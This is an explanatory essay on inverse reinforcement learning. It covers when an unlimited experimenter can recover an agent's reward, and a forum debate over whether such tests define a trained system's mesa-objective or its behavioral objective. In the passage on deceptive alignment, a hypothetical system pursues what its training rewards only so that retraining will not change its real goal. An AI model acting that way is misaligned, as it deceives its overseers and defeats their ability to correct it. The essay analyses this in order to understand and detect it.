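An agent with rewards of 10, 60, 30 and 20 would have made the same choices throughout, and so would one with rewards of −5, 0, −3 and −4. The first seems to be collecting good things and the second to be escaping bad ones, but that difference doesn't affect what either does, so no environment can reveal it.

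### The standard gamble

Researchers studying human choice knew this method long before inverse reinforcement learning existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* traces it to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and, after him, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of expected utility. In its example, a person prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. The order alone doesn't show whether the person finds Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, an experimenter offers a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varies the chance of Cardiff until the person is indifferent. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

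Health researchers call the same procedure the "standard gamble". In *Societal preference values for advanced melanoma health states*, interviewers asked members of the public in Britain and Australia to imagine having a particular stage of the disease. Respondents chose between remaining in that state and taking a gamble between full health and death. The interviewers varied the probability of full health until the respondent was indifferent, and that probability was the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* defines the value in the same way. Full health and death serve as the best and worst states. The researchers can name these in advance, whereas Amin and Singh's experimenter has to hold the tournaments first to find them.

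In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) acknowledge that their approach resembles work on eliciting preferences, but note that they rely only on observing behavior, while that work can use answers to questions. The difference matters when a system can't answer questions or nobody trusts its answers.

The two approaches also differ in what they assume. Measuring with lotteries works only if the person values a lottery at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that this follows, for a suitable choice of utilities, if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Amin and Singh build the averaging into their model, in which an optimal agent maximizes its expected total reward. The method would mismeasure the rewards of an agent that disliked risk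 for its own sake. Such an agent might refuse the first gamble in state 3, and the experimenter would then put that state's reward above 0.5.

The two approaches leave the same things undetermined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the utilities are unique only up to a positive factor and an added constant, so they don't allow comparisons between people. For one person the three holidays might range from "living hell to a dream come true", and for another from bad to quite bad, even though both make the same choices. The canonical form of a reward has the same limitation. It gives every agent that isn't indifferent a best state worth 1 and a worst state worth 0, so the numbers show what an agent would trade for what, but not how much it cares compared with another agent.

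### Adding known rewards

The 2017 paper shows how an experimenter can recover the scale as well. Amin and colleagues consider a human who has the same private reward function in every task. Each task also has its own reward function, which the experimenter knows, and the human acts optimally for the sum of the two. In their driving example, the private part covers things that are hard to spell out, like courtesy to pedestrians, and the task reward might be for parking in a tight space. In the most favorable case they study, the experimenter chooses both the environment and the task rewards.

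The experimenter picks any state as a reference, treats its private reward as zero, and gives no task reward there. In every other state $s$, the human can stay or move to the reference state, which has no exit. The human stays if the private reward $\theta(s)$ plus the task reward $R(s)$ is positive, and leaves if the sum is negative. The experimenter varies $R(s)$ to find the value at which the human switches between staying and leaving, which is $-\theta(s)$. Private rewards lie between −1 and 1 by assumption, so the search starts with $R(s) = 0$ and halves the range of possible values with each test. The experimenter changes only the task rewards and uses the same environment throughout.

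For example, suppose the private rewards of four states are 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With state 1 as the reference, state 3 is worth 0.2. The human stays in state 3 when there is no task reward, so its value is at least 0. The human leaves when the task reward is −0.5 or −0.25 but stays when it is −0.125, so the value is between 0.125 and 0.25. For a second person whose private rewards are half as large, state 3 is worth 0.1. This person gives the same first three answers but leaves at −0.125. The two people have the same canonical form, so an experimenter could not tell them apart by choosing environments alone.

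The experimenter can give every state its own payment in the same task, as with the gambles. Any state can serve as the reference, so the experimenter doesn't need the tournaments. The number of demonstrations therefore grows as $\log(1/\epsilon)$ and doesn't depend on the number of states. The experimenter also needs slightly less information than a full policy. It is enough to know the share of discounted time the human spends in each state after starting in a random state other than the reference. If the share for a state is zero, the human leaves it at once.

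Two private reward functions that differ by the same constant in every state lead to the same behavior in every task, for the reason given earlier. Amin and colleagues also prove that this is the only remaining ambiguity. Suppose that $\theta$ and $\theta'$ differ by more than a constant, and choose the task reward $R = -\theta'$. A person with $\theta'$ then gets zero reward in every state, so every policy is optimal for them. A person with $\theta$ gets $\theta - \theta'$, which is higher in some state $j$ than in some state $i$. If the environment lets people in $i$ either stay or move to $j$ permanently, staying is a mistake for the person with $\theta$ but not for the person with $\theta'$.

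The same method can also distinguish a reward function from its double. If $\theta$ is twice $\theta'$, the task reward cancels $\theta'$ but leaves half of $\theta$. The method cannot detect an added constant, because every policy spends all its time in some state, so the constant adds the same amount to every policy's value.

The trivial reward is also no longer a special case, although the paper doesn't discuss this at length. A person with no private preferences responds only to the task rewards. They leave any state with a fine and stay in any state with a payment, however small either is, so the search converges to zero in every state. The 2017 theorem correctly makes no exception for constant rewards.

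According to a footnote in the paper, which cites the 2016 paper, an "only slightly more complex proof" covers the case in which all the task rewards are zero. That is true only in the weaker sense of identification used in 2016. Without task rewards, someone with $\theta$ and someone with half of $\theta$ behave identically, so no method can find the private rewards to within a small error. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the 2017 result as identification up to scale and shift, which fits the version without task rewards but understates the one with them. The stronger result requires the subject to add the experimenter's task rewards to its own rewards at their stated value, which is a much stronger assumption than that it acts in whatever environment it is placed in.

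Imperfect choices can also reveal the reward's scale. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* studies agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. How often such an agent takes the worse option depends on how much worse it is, whereas an optimal agent always takes the better option, however small the margin. The paper proves that two environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, if the environments differ in the right way and the observer knows the exact probability of each action. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives further conditions for several experts who share a reward function but face different transition probabilities. It also gives a negative result for environments with exogenous variables, which are features that the agent's actions don't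 affect. The omnipotent experimenter avoids this problem by building environments where the agent can choose whether to reach any given state.

### What the proofs take for granted

Amin and Singh assume that every environment has the same finite set of states and actions, and that each state's reward is the same in all of them. The experimenter can change the transitions into and out of state 3, but state 3 still gives the agent a reward of 3. The experimenter must also be able to realize every possible set of transition probabilities. Amin and Singh call this unrealistic and go on to study an experimenter with a restricted choice of environments.

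Both stages work only if the reward depends on the state alone, so that the best state gives the same reward whether the agent has been there all along, has just moved there or has reached it through a gamble. If the reward could also depend on the action or on the previous state, an agent's refusal to gamble might mean only that it dislikes gambling.

The agent must be optimal in every environment, including ones unlike any it has seen, so it must know each new environment's transition probabilities and plan perfectly with them. One mistake can leave the estimate permanently wrong. Suppose that in experiment 3 the agent mistakenly stays in state 3 when it should gamble. The experimenter then looks for the reward between 0.5 and 1. The agent acts optimally from then on and accepts every later gamble, so the estimate converges to 0.5. The true value is 0.4, but no later experiment tests values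 below 0.5, so the experimenter never discovers the error.

Finally, the experimenter must see full policies, including what the agent would do in states it never enters. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that observing the whole policy can be unrealistic when some states can't be reached from the start. The count of 49 experiments for a million states depends on seeing full policies. In the same environments, a single run from a single starting state shows only one choice, because the agent then settles permanently. An experimenter limited to one such run per experiment would need more than ten million experiments. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work under roughly that limit. Their learner also chooses the environments, but it sees only one demonstration in each and a fixed number overall, since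 demonstrations by people are expensive.

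## Which objective the unlimited experimenter defines

In 2021 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, proposed using Amin and Singh's omnipotent experimenter to define a trained system's objective. In comments on a forum post by Abram Demski, he first used the experimenter to define the mesa-objective, but later decided that he had the definitions backwards and that the experimenter recovers the behavioral objective. Neither version matches the 2019 paper, in which the mesa-objective depends on a system's internal workings and no set of tests defines it.

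### Demski's question about intent

Demski asked what "intent" should mean in Hubinger's term "intent alignment". Hubinger calls an agent intent aligned if optimally pursuing its behavioral objective would do no harm. In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021), Demski objected that an observer finds the behavioral objective by looking at what the system actually accomplishes. Intent alignment then becomes a fact about the system's impact, and it is unclear why anyone should list it separately from impact alignment.

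He proposed using the mesa-objective instead. An agent would be intent aligned if the optimal policy for its mesa-objective would be good for humans. He replaced capability robustness with "inner robustness", which means performing well on the mesa-objective even in conditions unlike training. Outer and inner alignment then give intent alignment directly, and intent alignment together with inner robustness gives impact alignment.

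In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, so the robot cleans well. After training, it vacuums up the soil from a potted plant. In Demski's terms, the robot is not intent aligned, but it may be perfectly inner robust, because it is still good at achieving its mesa-objective.

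The drawback, as Demski acknowledged, is that the new definitions apply only to systems that have a mesa-objective. He also regretted that the scheme no longer includes objective robustness, though he suggested that it belonged with the generalization-focused approach anyway. One commenter thought the restriction to systems with a mesa-objective was too severe. They did not expect mesa-optimizers to appear in practice, and pointed out that if intention requires a mesa-objective, then humans can't act intentionally either. They wanted a notion of intent that also covers messier goals, such as several heuristics that compete to determine behavior.

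Demski replied that behavioral objectives rely on much the same assumption. Both kinds of objective summarize a policy by a function that it maximizes, and they differ only in whether the system itself "thinks explicitly in those terms". That is a good answer to anyone who accepts behavioral objectives but rejects mesa-objectives because real systems are not neat maximizers. But the difference still matters, because a behavioral summary can also apply to a system that runs no search.

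### The mesa-objective as what survives every test

Harris strongly agreed with Demski and added another argument. Suppose some tests leave several candidate objectives, and a tester picks one of them to measure the agent's capability in new conditions. If the agent does badly, the tester may conclude that it has lost some of its skill, when it never had that objective and only seemed to because of the tests chosen so far. With the vacuuming robot, a tester who assumed that its objective was clean floors would see soil all over the carpet and record a failure of capability, even though the robot had succeeded in filling its bag.

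Harris wanted to measure capability against something that doesn't change with the choice of tests, so he used Amin and Singh's experimenter to find it. The experimenter splits the world into an agent and an environment, exposes the agent to every environment that the laws of physics allow, and records what it does. Any objective consistent with the whole record is a valid mesa-objective. The behavioral objectives are those consistent with the agent's behavior in the smaller set of environments actually tried.

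When another participant doubted that any objective could hold across every environment, Harris cited the theorem that the unlimited experimenter can recover the reward up to its units and zero point. He then argued that the recovered reward must be the mesa-objective, because any other candidate would conflict with the agent's behavior in at least one environment.

This version is attractive because it defines the mesa-objective by what an observer could in principle see, so nobody has to read the internals of a large neural network to know what the term means. It also gives the right answer for a perfectly competent agent. If the vacuuming robot understands every environment and plans without error, in some environment it will give up a clean floor for a fuller bag, and the experimenter can rule out "clean floors" as its objective.

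The argument fails for an agent that makes mistakes. An action that conflicts with an objective counts against that objective only if the agent never acts against its own goals. Harris had mentioned three technical caveats, and the assumption of an optimal policy turned out to be the one that mattered. The other two were the finite number of states and the fixed list of states and actions.

### Why Harris reversed the definitions

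Harris withdrew the proposal in a later comment. He explained that he had thought a mesa-optimizer's actions could not contradict its mesa-objective, but now saw that people are a counterexample.

The example uses an analogy from the 2019 paper. Evolution selects organisms roughly for how well they spread their genes, much as training selects networks for how well they score. It produced human brains, which search for ways to reach their own goals and place little explicit value on spreading genes, so a human is a mesa-optimizer from evolution's point of view. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the analogy won't survive intense scrutiny. Suppose, Harris wrote, that a person's mesa-objective is to maximize happiness. People frequently do things that don't maximize their happiness, so an experimenter who saw such a person in every possible situation would rule out happiness as the objective,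 even though it is the person's mesa-objective.

Hubinger and colleagues had already allowed for this. In what they call suboptimality alignment, a mesa-optimizer with the wrong goal behaves well only because its reasoning is defective. It may lack information, have too little computing power or decide irrationally. Their example is the robot that cleans because it wrongly believes dirt is destroyed, so its actions contradict its mesa-objective.

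In Harris's reversed version, the behavioral objective is what the agent turns out to pursue in every environment, and a mesa-objective is what it turns out to pursue in some subset of environments. The natural subset is one where we suspect that the agent pursues a goal coherently. Harris also thought that this version better fitted the phrase "perfect inverse reinforcement learning", and he seems right, because the 2019 paper uses the phrase for the behavioral objective and never for the mesa-objective.

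The part about mesa-objectives is weaker. Restricting attention to a coherent subset deals with occasional lapses, because the experimenter can leave out the conditions in which the person acts against their own happiness, but it doesn't deal with a consistent misjudgment. For example, someone might always take the better-paid of two jobs because they falsely believe that more money will make them happier. Their choices among job offers would be coherent, and experiments on those choices would reveal a desire for money. To exclude these choices, the experimenter would already need to know that the person wants happiness, which is what the experiments were meant to find out.

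### The reversed version as an intersection

Amin and Singh's notation makes the reversed version precise. Let $\pi_E$ be the policy that the agent follows in environment $E$, and let $K(E, \pi_E)$ be the set of rewards under which that policy is optimal. For a class of environments $\mathcal{D}$, the consistent set is

$$K(\mathcal{D}) = \bigcap_{E \in \mathcal{D}} K(E, \pi_E).$$

$\mathcal{U}^*$ denotes the class of all environments on a fixed list of states and actions. Harris's behavioral objective is $K(\mathcal{U}^*)$, and the candidates for a mesa-objective on the subset $\mathcal{D}$ are the members of $K(\mathcal{D})$. His first version used the same two sets but swapped their names.

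Enlarging the class can only shrink the result. If $\mathcal{D}$ is part of a larger class $\mathcal{D}'$, a reward in $K(\mathcal{D}')$ fits the agent's policy in every environment of $\mathcal{D}'$, and so in every environment of $\mathcal{D}$ as well. Hence

$$\mathcal{D} \subseteq \mathcal{D}' \quad \Rightarrow \quad K(\mathcal{D}') \subseteq K(\mathcal{D}).$$

Amin and Singh prove from this that experiments have diminishing returns. Adding an experiment to a list of experiments never rules out more rewards than adding it to only part of that list.

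The set never becomes empty, because a reward that is equal in every state fits any behavior. The binary search shows that all nontrivial rewards in $K(\mathcal{U}^*)$ have the same canonical form. Suppose that two nontrivial rewards both fit the agent's policy in every environment. The agent then behaves as an optimal agent with either reward would, so the search's single estimate must be within $\epsilon$ of both canonical forms. The two forms therefore differ by at most $2\epsilon$ in any state. The experimenter can make $\epsilon$ as small as they like, so the forms must be the same.

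This argument doesn't assume that the agent is optimal, or even that it has a reward function. For any system with a definite policy in each environment, $K(\mathcal{U}^*)$ contains at most one nontrivial objective, up to a choice of units. This result improves on the 2019 definition, which gives no reason to expect only one.

### A goal in each environment and none overall

Harris noticed that there may well be no nontrivial reward that meets every condition the agent's behavior puts on it. He called the behavioral objective "overdetermined" in that case.

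The smallest example has three states, a, b and c, and three environments built like the pairwise tests in the tournament. Each environment pairs two of the states. From either one, the agent can stay or switch to the other, and it cannot leave the third state.

- With a and b as the pair, the agent stays in a and moves from b to a, so $r_a \ge r_b$.
- With b and c as the pair, it stays in b and moves from c to b, so $r_b \ge r_c$.
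- With c and a as the pair, it stays in c and moves from a to c, so $r_c \ge r_a$.

The agent's choice in each environment alone fits a definite goal. An observer who saw only the first would reasonably report that the agent wants to be in a. Together the choices require $r_a \ge r_b \ge r_c \ge r_a$, which is possible only if all three rewards are equal. If each reward can be anything from 0 to 1, the first environment leaves half of the possible rewards, the first two leave a sixth, and all three leave only the line on which the rewards are equal, which has no volume. The tests also have diminishing returns. The choice between c and a would rule out half of all possible rewards if it came first, a third if it came after the choice between a and b, and a sixth if it came last.

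The agent's choices in any two of the environments still fit a definite ranking, but the ranking depends on which two. The first and second rank a highest, the second and third rank b highest, and the third and first rank c highest. So the observer's account of what the agent wants when it chooses between b and c depends on which other environment the observer considers along with that one, and nothing in the behavior favors one pairing over another.

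Harris pointed out that an overdetermined objective may mean that the system never pursues anything coherently, or that it coherently pursues one objective in some conditions and a different one in others. For example, an agent might head for a when the outcome of every move is certain, and for c when any move involves chance. Only the trivial reward fits its behavior across all environments. Yet an observer who knew the two conditions could predict its behavior in an untried environment, and this grouping of environments is much less arbitrary than any pair from the cycle. The unrestricted definition gives the same answer for both agents, and may also give it for an agent with a clear goal that makes a single mistake.

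For this reason Harris suggested asking more narrowly whether a nontrivial utility function remains after all the experiments that a given subset allows. This question bears on Hubinger and colleagues' explicit assumption that a system that runs a search has enough structure for one to expect a coherent objective. They add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

A "no" to Harris's question shows that no nontrivial reward on those states accounts for what the system did. A "yes" means little unless the subset is large. In the example with three states, the three choices can be made in eight ways, and only two of them form a cycle, so an agent that made each choice by coin toss would pass three times out of four. With ten states and all 45 pairs, the chance that some nontrivial reward accounts for such an agent's choices falls to about 4%.

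### Whether the behavioral objective is an invariant

According to Harris, the reversed version makes the behavioral objective, and not the mesa-objective, a "reliable invariant of the agent". This must be true in one sense, because the experimenter has already run every test and no further test can change the result. But a complete list of what the agent does in every environment is invariant in the same sense. The theorem also shows that, for an optimal agent with a nontrivial reward, a few numbers can replace the list.

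The claim may not hold for the experimenter Harris first described, who tries every environment that the laws of physics allow. That class is smaller than the one in the theorem, which includes every possible set of transition probabilities, so by the rule about larger and smaller classes it may rule out fewer rewards. For example, if no physically possible environment gives the agent any choice about whether it ends up in state c, then no test limits the reward of c, and the tests don't determine a single objective.

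Behavior can also change while the goal stays the same. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer that could reach its goal by a simple strategy, which happens to suit its programmers, or by a complicated one, which does not. At first it knows only the simple strategy, but after running for long enough it finds the complicated one and the good behavior stops. An experimenter who tested it before and after could recover two different rewards, or a nontrivial reward on one occasion and none on the other, even though the mesa-objective, in the sense of the 2019 paper, had not changed. Amin and Singh avoid this difficulty by giving the agent a fixed policy in each environment.

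The reversal also changed which definition of capability robustness Harris's argument supports, though he didn't spell this out. In his earlier comment, he had argued for measuring capability against whichever objective is stable, and he had taken this to support Demski's redefinition. He later wrote that everything in that comment still held with the two terms exchanged. But once the behavioral objective is the stable one, the same argument supports Hubinger's original definition.

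With an unlimited experimenter, however, Hubinger's definition is no longer useful, because it makes every agent capability robust. A reward is in $K(\mathcal{U}^*)$ exactly when every policy in the record is optimal under it, so no agent can do badly on its behavioral objective. If every optimal policy for that objective is harmless, the agent's actual policy is harmless too, because it is one of them. Intent alignment therefore implies impact alignment on its own. This comes close to proving Demski's informal complaint that Hubinger's definition turns intent into a fact about impact.

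Demanding a perfect fit everywhere also removes the distinction, illustrated by the green-arrow mazes, between a model's goal and its ability to reach it. If the model gets lost in a larger maze, that now counts against the arrow being its goal. To keep the distinction, the observer must infer the goal from mazes in which the model is competent and then judge its performance in others. That requires a restricted set of environments, which Harris had reserved for the mesa-objective.

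### Whether a system has one mesa-objective

Harris also concluded that it is "strictly incorrect" to refer to "the" mesa-objective of an agent, because any mesa-objective is relative to a subset of conditions, which needs to be stated. This follows from his definition, since different subsets have different sets of consistent objectives, and even one subset usually leaves many candidates.

Under the 2019 definition, one would look for the mesa-objective in the algorithm that the system runs. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, an agent that plans by searching a tree of possible futures. Someone who can read such a search can identify the quantity it uses to rank the branches without first specifying a set of test environments. In their account, the mesa-objective determines the behavioral objective, so an observer who starts from behavior is inferring a cause from its effect.

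Even an unlimited experimenter can get this inference wrong. Suppose an agent searches for ways to reach state a but always mistakes a for b and b for a. It acts in every environment exactly as an agent that wants b would, so the experimenter finds no inconsistency and confidently recovers a reward for b.

A defender of Harris's first version could reply that this agent wants b. If b always triggers the agent's internal label for its goal, perhaps that label stands for b, whatever name we give it. This reply has some force, so reading a system's internals doesn't automatically settle what its goal is about. The reply is less convincing for the robot that thinks dirt is destroyed. That robot can be right about everything else, and it will stop cleaning as soon as it learns the truth about dirt, which a robot that wanted clean floors would not do.

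Rohin Shah, who had developed the generalization-focused approach, disagreed with Harris's subsets for a different reason. In the discussion of *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* he wrote that a mesa-objective "must apply on any input, or else it isn't a mesa-objective". He saw this as a weakness of the concept, because one can ask a system to behave acceptably on just the reasonably likely inputs, but he saw no way to relax the requirement for a mesa-objective similarly. He also doubted that real systems have one. He was content to talk about what a system is trying to do, as long as nobody insisted on turning that into a simple utility function.

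Harris's version does relax it, but loses much of what made a mesa-objective worth knowing. People want to know a system's goal so that they can predict what it will do in untested conditions, and a goal defined only for the tested conditions can't be used for that. Demski similarly didn't generally trust a perturbation set, the limited range of environments under consideration, to contain the change that will matter in the real world. One would at least need some assurance that the set is broad, and he suspected that anyone who could give that assurance would understand the problem well enough to frame it differently.

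The participant who had doubted Harris's first version suggested a compromise, in which a mesa-objective is relative to a perturbation set but must also be a function of the model's internal features. This suits a system with several competing heuristics, where different ones may govern behavior in different conditions. Harris is right that such a system has no single mesa-objective, but this is because of how the system works internally, and unlimited testing would not change that. Demski also describes a mind without a clear single objective. He imagines an agent that assigns values to many events and keeps adjusting them to be consistent with one another, with no central utility function and no sharp line between ends and means.

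The disagreement matters in practice for what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system has learned what its training rewards and pursues that during training, but only as a means to a different goal. Suppose its goal is to reach a, training rewards b, and it goes to b because training would otherwise change its goal. If the observer's list of states leaves out the threat of retraining, the training environments yield $r_b \ge r_a$. Harris's restricted procedure then gives the base objective as a candidate mesa-objective and rejects the system's actual goal. An experimenter who could also build convincing environments with no retraining would see the system go to a.

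## Which reward functions are allowed, and what no test can distinguish

In every example so far, the agent's reward has depended only on its current state. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can build any environment can recover a reward up to its units and zero point, but their theorem covers only rewards of this kind. If a reward may also depend on the agent's action, the move it has just made or everything it has done so far, some rival explanations will fit the results of every possible experiment.

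The three-state cycle shows that the conclusion about an agent can depend on which rewards are allowed. That agent chose a over b, b over c and c over a, and only the trivial state reward fitted all three choices. If rewards may depend on moves, a nontrivial reward also fits them. It gives 1 for moving from b to a, from c to b or from a to c, −1 for each of the opposite moves, and 0 for staying put. When the pair is a and b, an agent in b moves to a at once. It then stays there, because going to b would earn −1 and coming back would earn only 0.9 after discounting. The other two pairs work the same way.

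An observer who considers only state rewards finds no goal here, but one who considers rewards on moves finds that the agent likes going round in one direction, from a to c to b and back to a. A further experiment could test the second finding by putting the agent in an environment that allows all three moves, where an agent with this reward would circle forever.

### Rewards on transitions

Other rivals escape every such experiment. Take a reward $R(s,a,s')$ that depends on the state $s$ the agent leaves, the action $a$ and the state $s'$ it enters. Potential shaping adds the discounted change in some function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential:

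$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the transition probabilities. To see why, follow the agent along any path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and add up the extra terms:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0) + \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

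When the agent leaves a state, it loses whatever it gained on entering. After $n$ steps, a term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ is left over, but it shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Every path from $s_0$ therefore loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's expected total falls by that amount too, so the best policy is still the best. This holds for any transition probabilities, so the omnipotent experimenter cannot distinguish $R$ from $R'$ by changing them.

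In the three rooms, with a discount factor of 0.9, let the potential be 10 in room 2 and 0 in the other two rooms. The rewards become:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Room 1 to room 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Room 2 to room 1 | 1 | −9 |
| Room 2 to room 3 | 2 | −8 |
| Room 3 to room 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Stay in room 3 | 2 | 2 |

From rooms 1 and 2, the rewards in the last column leave the advantage of always going right over always going left unchanged, even though they seem to show an agent that loves getting into room 2 and hates leaving it. Starting from room 1, an agent that always goes right collects 9, then −8 discounted to −7.2, and then 2 at every later step, which is worth 16.2. This adds up to 18, the same as with the original rewards. Always going left still gives 10. From room 2, the totals for going right and going left fall from 20 and 10 to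 10 and 0, so right is still better by 10.

Shaping is consistent with the theorem about state rewards. The added term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ generally depends on two states, so a shaped state reward is usually no longer a state reward. The exception is a potential with the same value $k$ in every state, which adds the constant $(\gamma - 1)k$ to every reward, and the theorem already leaves an added constant undetermined.

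### Whose discount factor it is

The cancellation works only if the discount factor in the shaping matches the one the agent uses. If the agent uses a different factor $\gamma'$, the extra terms add up to

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma - \gamma')\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (\gamma')^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1}),$$

so the agent acts as if entering a state $s'$ paid an additional $(\gamma - \gamma')\Phi(s')$. In the three rooms, if the discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.4, this amounts to a bonus of 5 each time the agent enters room 2. An agent with the original rewards stays in room 1 if it starts there. An agent with the shaped rewards leaves immediately and then goes back and forth between rooms 2 and 3.

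A much smaller change would also expose the shaping, because the potential can be arbitrarily large. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a general version of this. If shaping can't affect the observed behavior at one discount factor, a reward function inferred from that behavior can't guarantee even the right optimal policy at another, however close the two factors are. The only exception is an environment where the agent's actions make no difference.

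The experimenter can use this test only if they are allowed to change the discount factor. Amin and Singh count the discount factor as part of the environment, so by their definition of behavioral equivalence, a shaped reward is different from the original. But their experimenter changes only the transition probabilities.

Building an environment with a chance of ending at every step doesn't imitate a lower discount factor if the end is a state on the list, such as an empty room with no exit. Shaping also applies to moves into that room, so the sum cancels as before. The experimenter would have to change how much the agent itself values later rewards. For a trained system, that generally means retraining, and the retrained system may not have the same goal. It therefore seems better to treat the discount factor as a property of the agent, in which case no experiment can remove the ambiguity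 due to shaping.

### Rewards on actions and histories

Rewards that depend on both state and action also can't always be identified up to scale and a constant. Suppose an agent can press a button or not, and gets a reward of 0 for not pressing. Pressing gives it −1 in room 1 and −5 in room 2. A second agent also gets 0 for not pressing, but pressing gives it −5 in room 1 and −1 in room 2. Neither reward function can be turned into the other by rescaling it and adding a constant. Yet neither agent ever presses, whatever the environment or discount factor, because any press makes the total reward negative, so the experimenter can't tell them apart with any test.

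Penalizing every action a policy never takes works across several environments only if the system always does the same thing in the same state. A reward defined on histories doesn't have that limit. In their existence proof, Leike and colleagues reward an agent for keeping its history within a chosen set, and the same idea extends to every environment at once.

Take any system whose next action depends only on what it has observed and done so far. This includes a trained network with fixed parameters, if it always gives the same output for the same input. Define a reward of 1 whenever the system's action is the one it would take after that history, and 0 otherwise. The system then collects 1 at every step, the most that anything could collect. This holds in every environment and at every discount factor. (If the experimenter tells the system about the environment in advance, that description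 counts as the first part of the history.)

With history rewards, perfect inverse reinforcement learning can explain any system's behavior. The explanation is useless for prediction, because nobody can work out what the reward favors without already knowing what the system does. It also fits when the system has a real goal. If an agent's goal is to reach room 3 and it plans perfectly, "reach room 3" and "do what this agent does" both fit everything it ever does.

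Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap has an objective only because of a reward like this. To see what a state-based definition implies, suppose there are two states, "water in the bottle" and "water on the floor", and two actions, "hold still" and "move". The cap always holds still. In the ordinary environment, holding still leads to water in the bottle and moving leads to water on the floor. If the cap is optimal, then

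$$r_{\text{bottle}} \ge r_{\text{floor}}.$$

The experimenter then builds the reverse environment, in which holding still puts the water on the floor. The cap holds still again, so $r_{\text{floor}} \ge r_{\text{bottle}}$ as well. The two rewards must be equal, so only the trivial reward remains. By the state-based definition, the cap has no objective concerning the water. That seems right, since when people say a bottle cap doesn't want anything, they mean roughly that it would behave the same way if its behavior had the opposite effect.

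But the same test gives the wrong answer for a person who refuses to lie whatever the consequences. If the experimenter reverses the consequences, this person still tells the truth, so the test finds no goal here either. A natural remedy is to add a state called "has just lied". *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that extra states can usually replace a reward on transitions, though an observer may have no data about those states.

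The remedy has another problem when the experimenter controls every transition, because they could put an honest person in the state "has just lied" after a true statement. The test would then measure how much the person minds being recorded as a liar rather than lying itself. If the experimenter has to keep the record accurate, the person's refusal to lie counts as a goal again. But then a state called "has just held still" would give the bottle cap an objective too. So a rule that restricts rewards to states must also specify what a state may record.

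### What one environment leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to a transition reward an observer cannot detect in one known environment, even with unlimited data. The answer depends on what the observer sees. They consider optimal agents and two standard kinds of noisy agent, which choose better actions more often than worse ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later added the case where the observer knows how the reward ranks all policies.

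| What the observer knows | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | The worth of each state, and how far each other action falls short |
| The exact action probabilities of a noisy agent | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| The ranking of all policies | Potential shaping, redistribution and scale |

The first row leaves the most open. The observer may choose any number $\psi(s)$ as the worth of each state, and then any reward will do as long as

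$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\psi(S')\big] \le \psi(s),$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is an optimal action. ($S'$ is the next state, which may be random.) This row assumes that the observer knows about ties. If the agent shows only one of several equally good actions, even the trivial reward remains possible.

Redistribution means moving reward between the possible outcomes of the same action without changing the average. Suppose an action in room 2 leads to room 1 or room 3 on a coin toss. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as 5 for reaching room 1 and −3 for reaching room 3. The agent can't choose between the outcomes, so its behavior is the same. The observer can also assign any reward to a transition that never happens.

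An experimenter can generally detect redistribution, unlike shaping, by changing the transition probabilities. If the chance of reaching room 1 falls to 10%, the average of 5 and −3 becomes −2.2, while the average of 1 and 1 is still 1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the danger with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right may also drift diagonally. Two rewards lead to the same behavior on the slippery grid, but once it stops being slippery, one makes the agent go right and the other left.

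Any change in the transition probabilities, however small, is enough to cause this kind of failure. For every true reward, some other reward fits the behavior in the first environment equally well and is badly wrong in the second. This result requires rewards that can vary with the next state. A reward that depends only on the state, or on the state and action, can't be redistributed across next states because it is the same for all of them.

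### What all environments leave open

New transition probabilities generally expose redistribution but never shaping, so one might expect only shaping and scale to remain undetermined after every possible test. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves this for an observer who knows more than the experimenter does, namely the agent's preferences among all lotteries over whole paths from a given starting state. Two rewards give the same preferences if and only if they differ by shaping and a positive factor. This is the von Neumann–Morgenstern result applied to paths instead of holidays.

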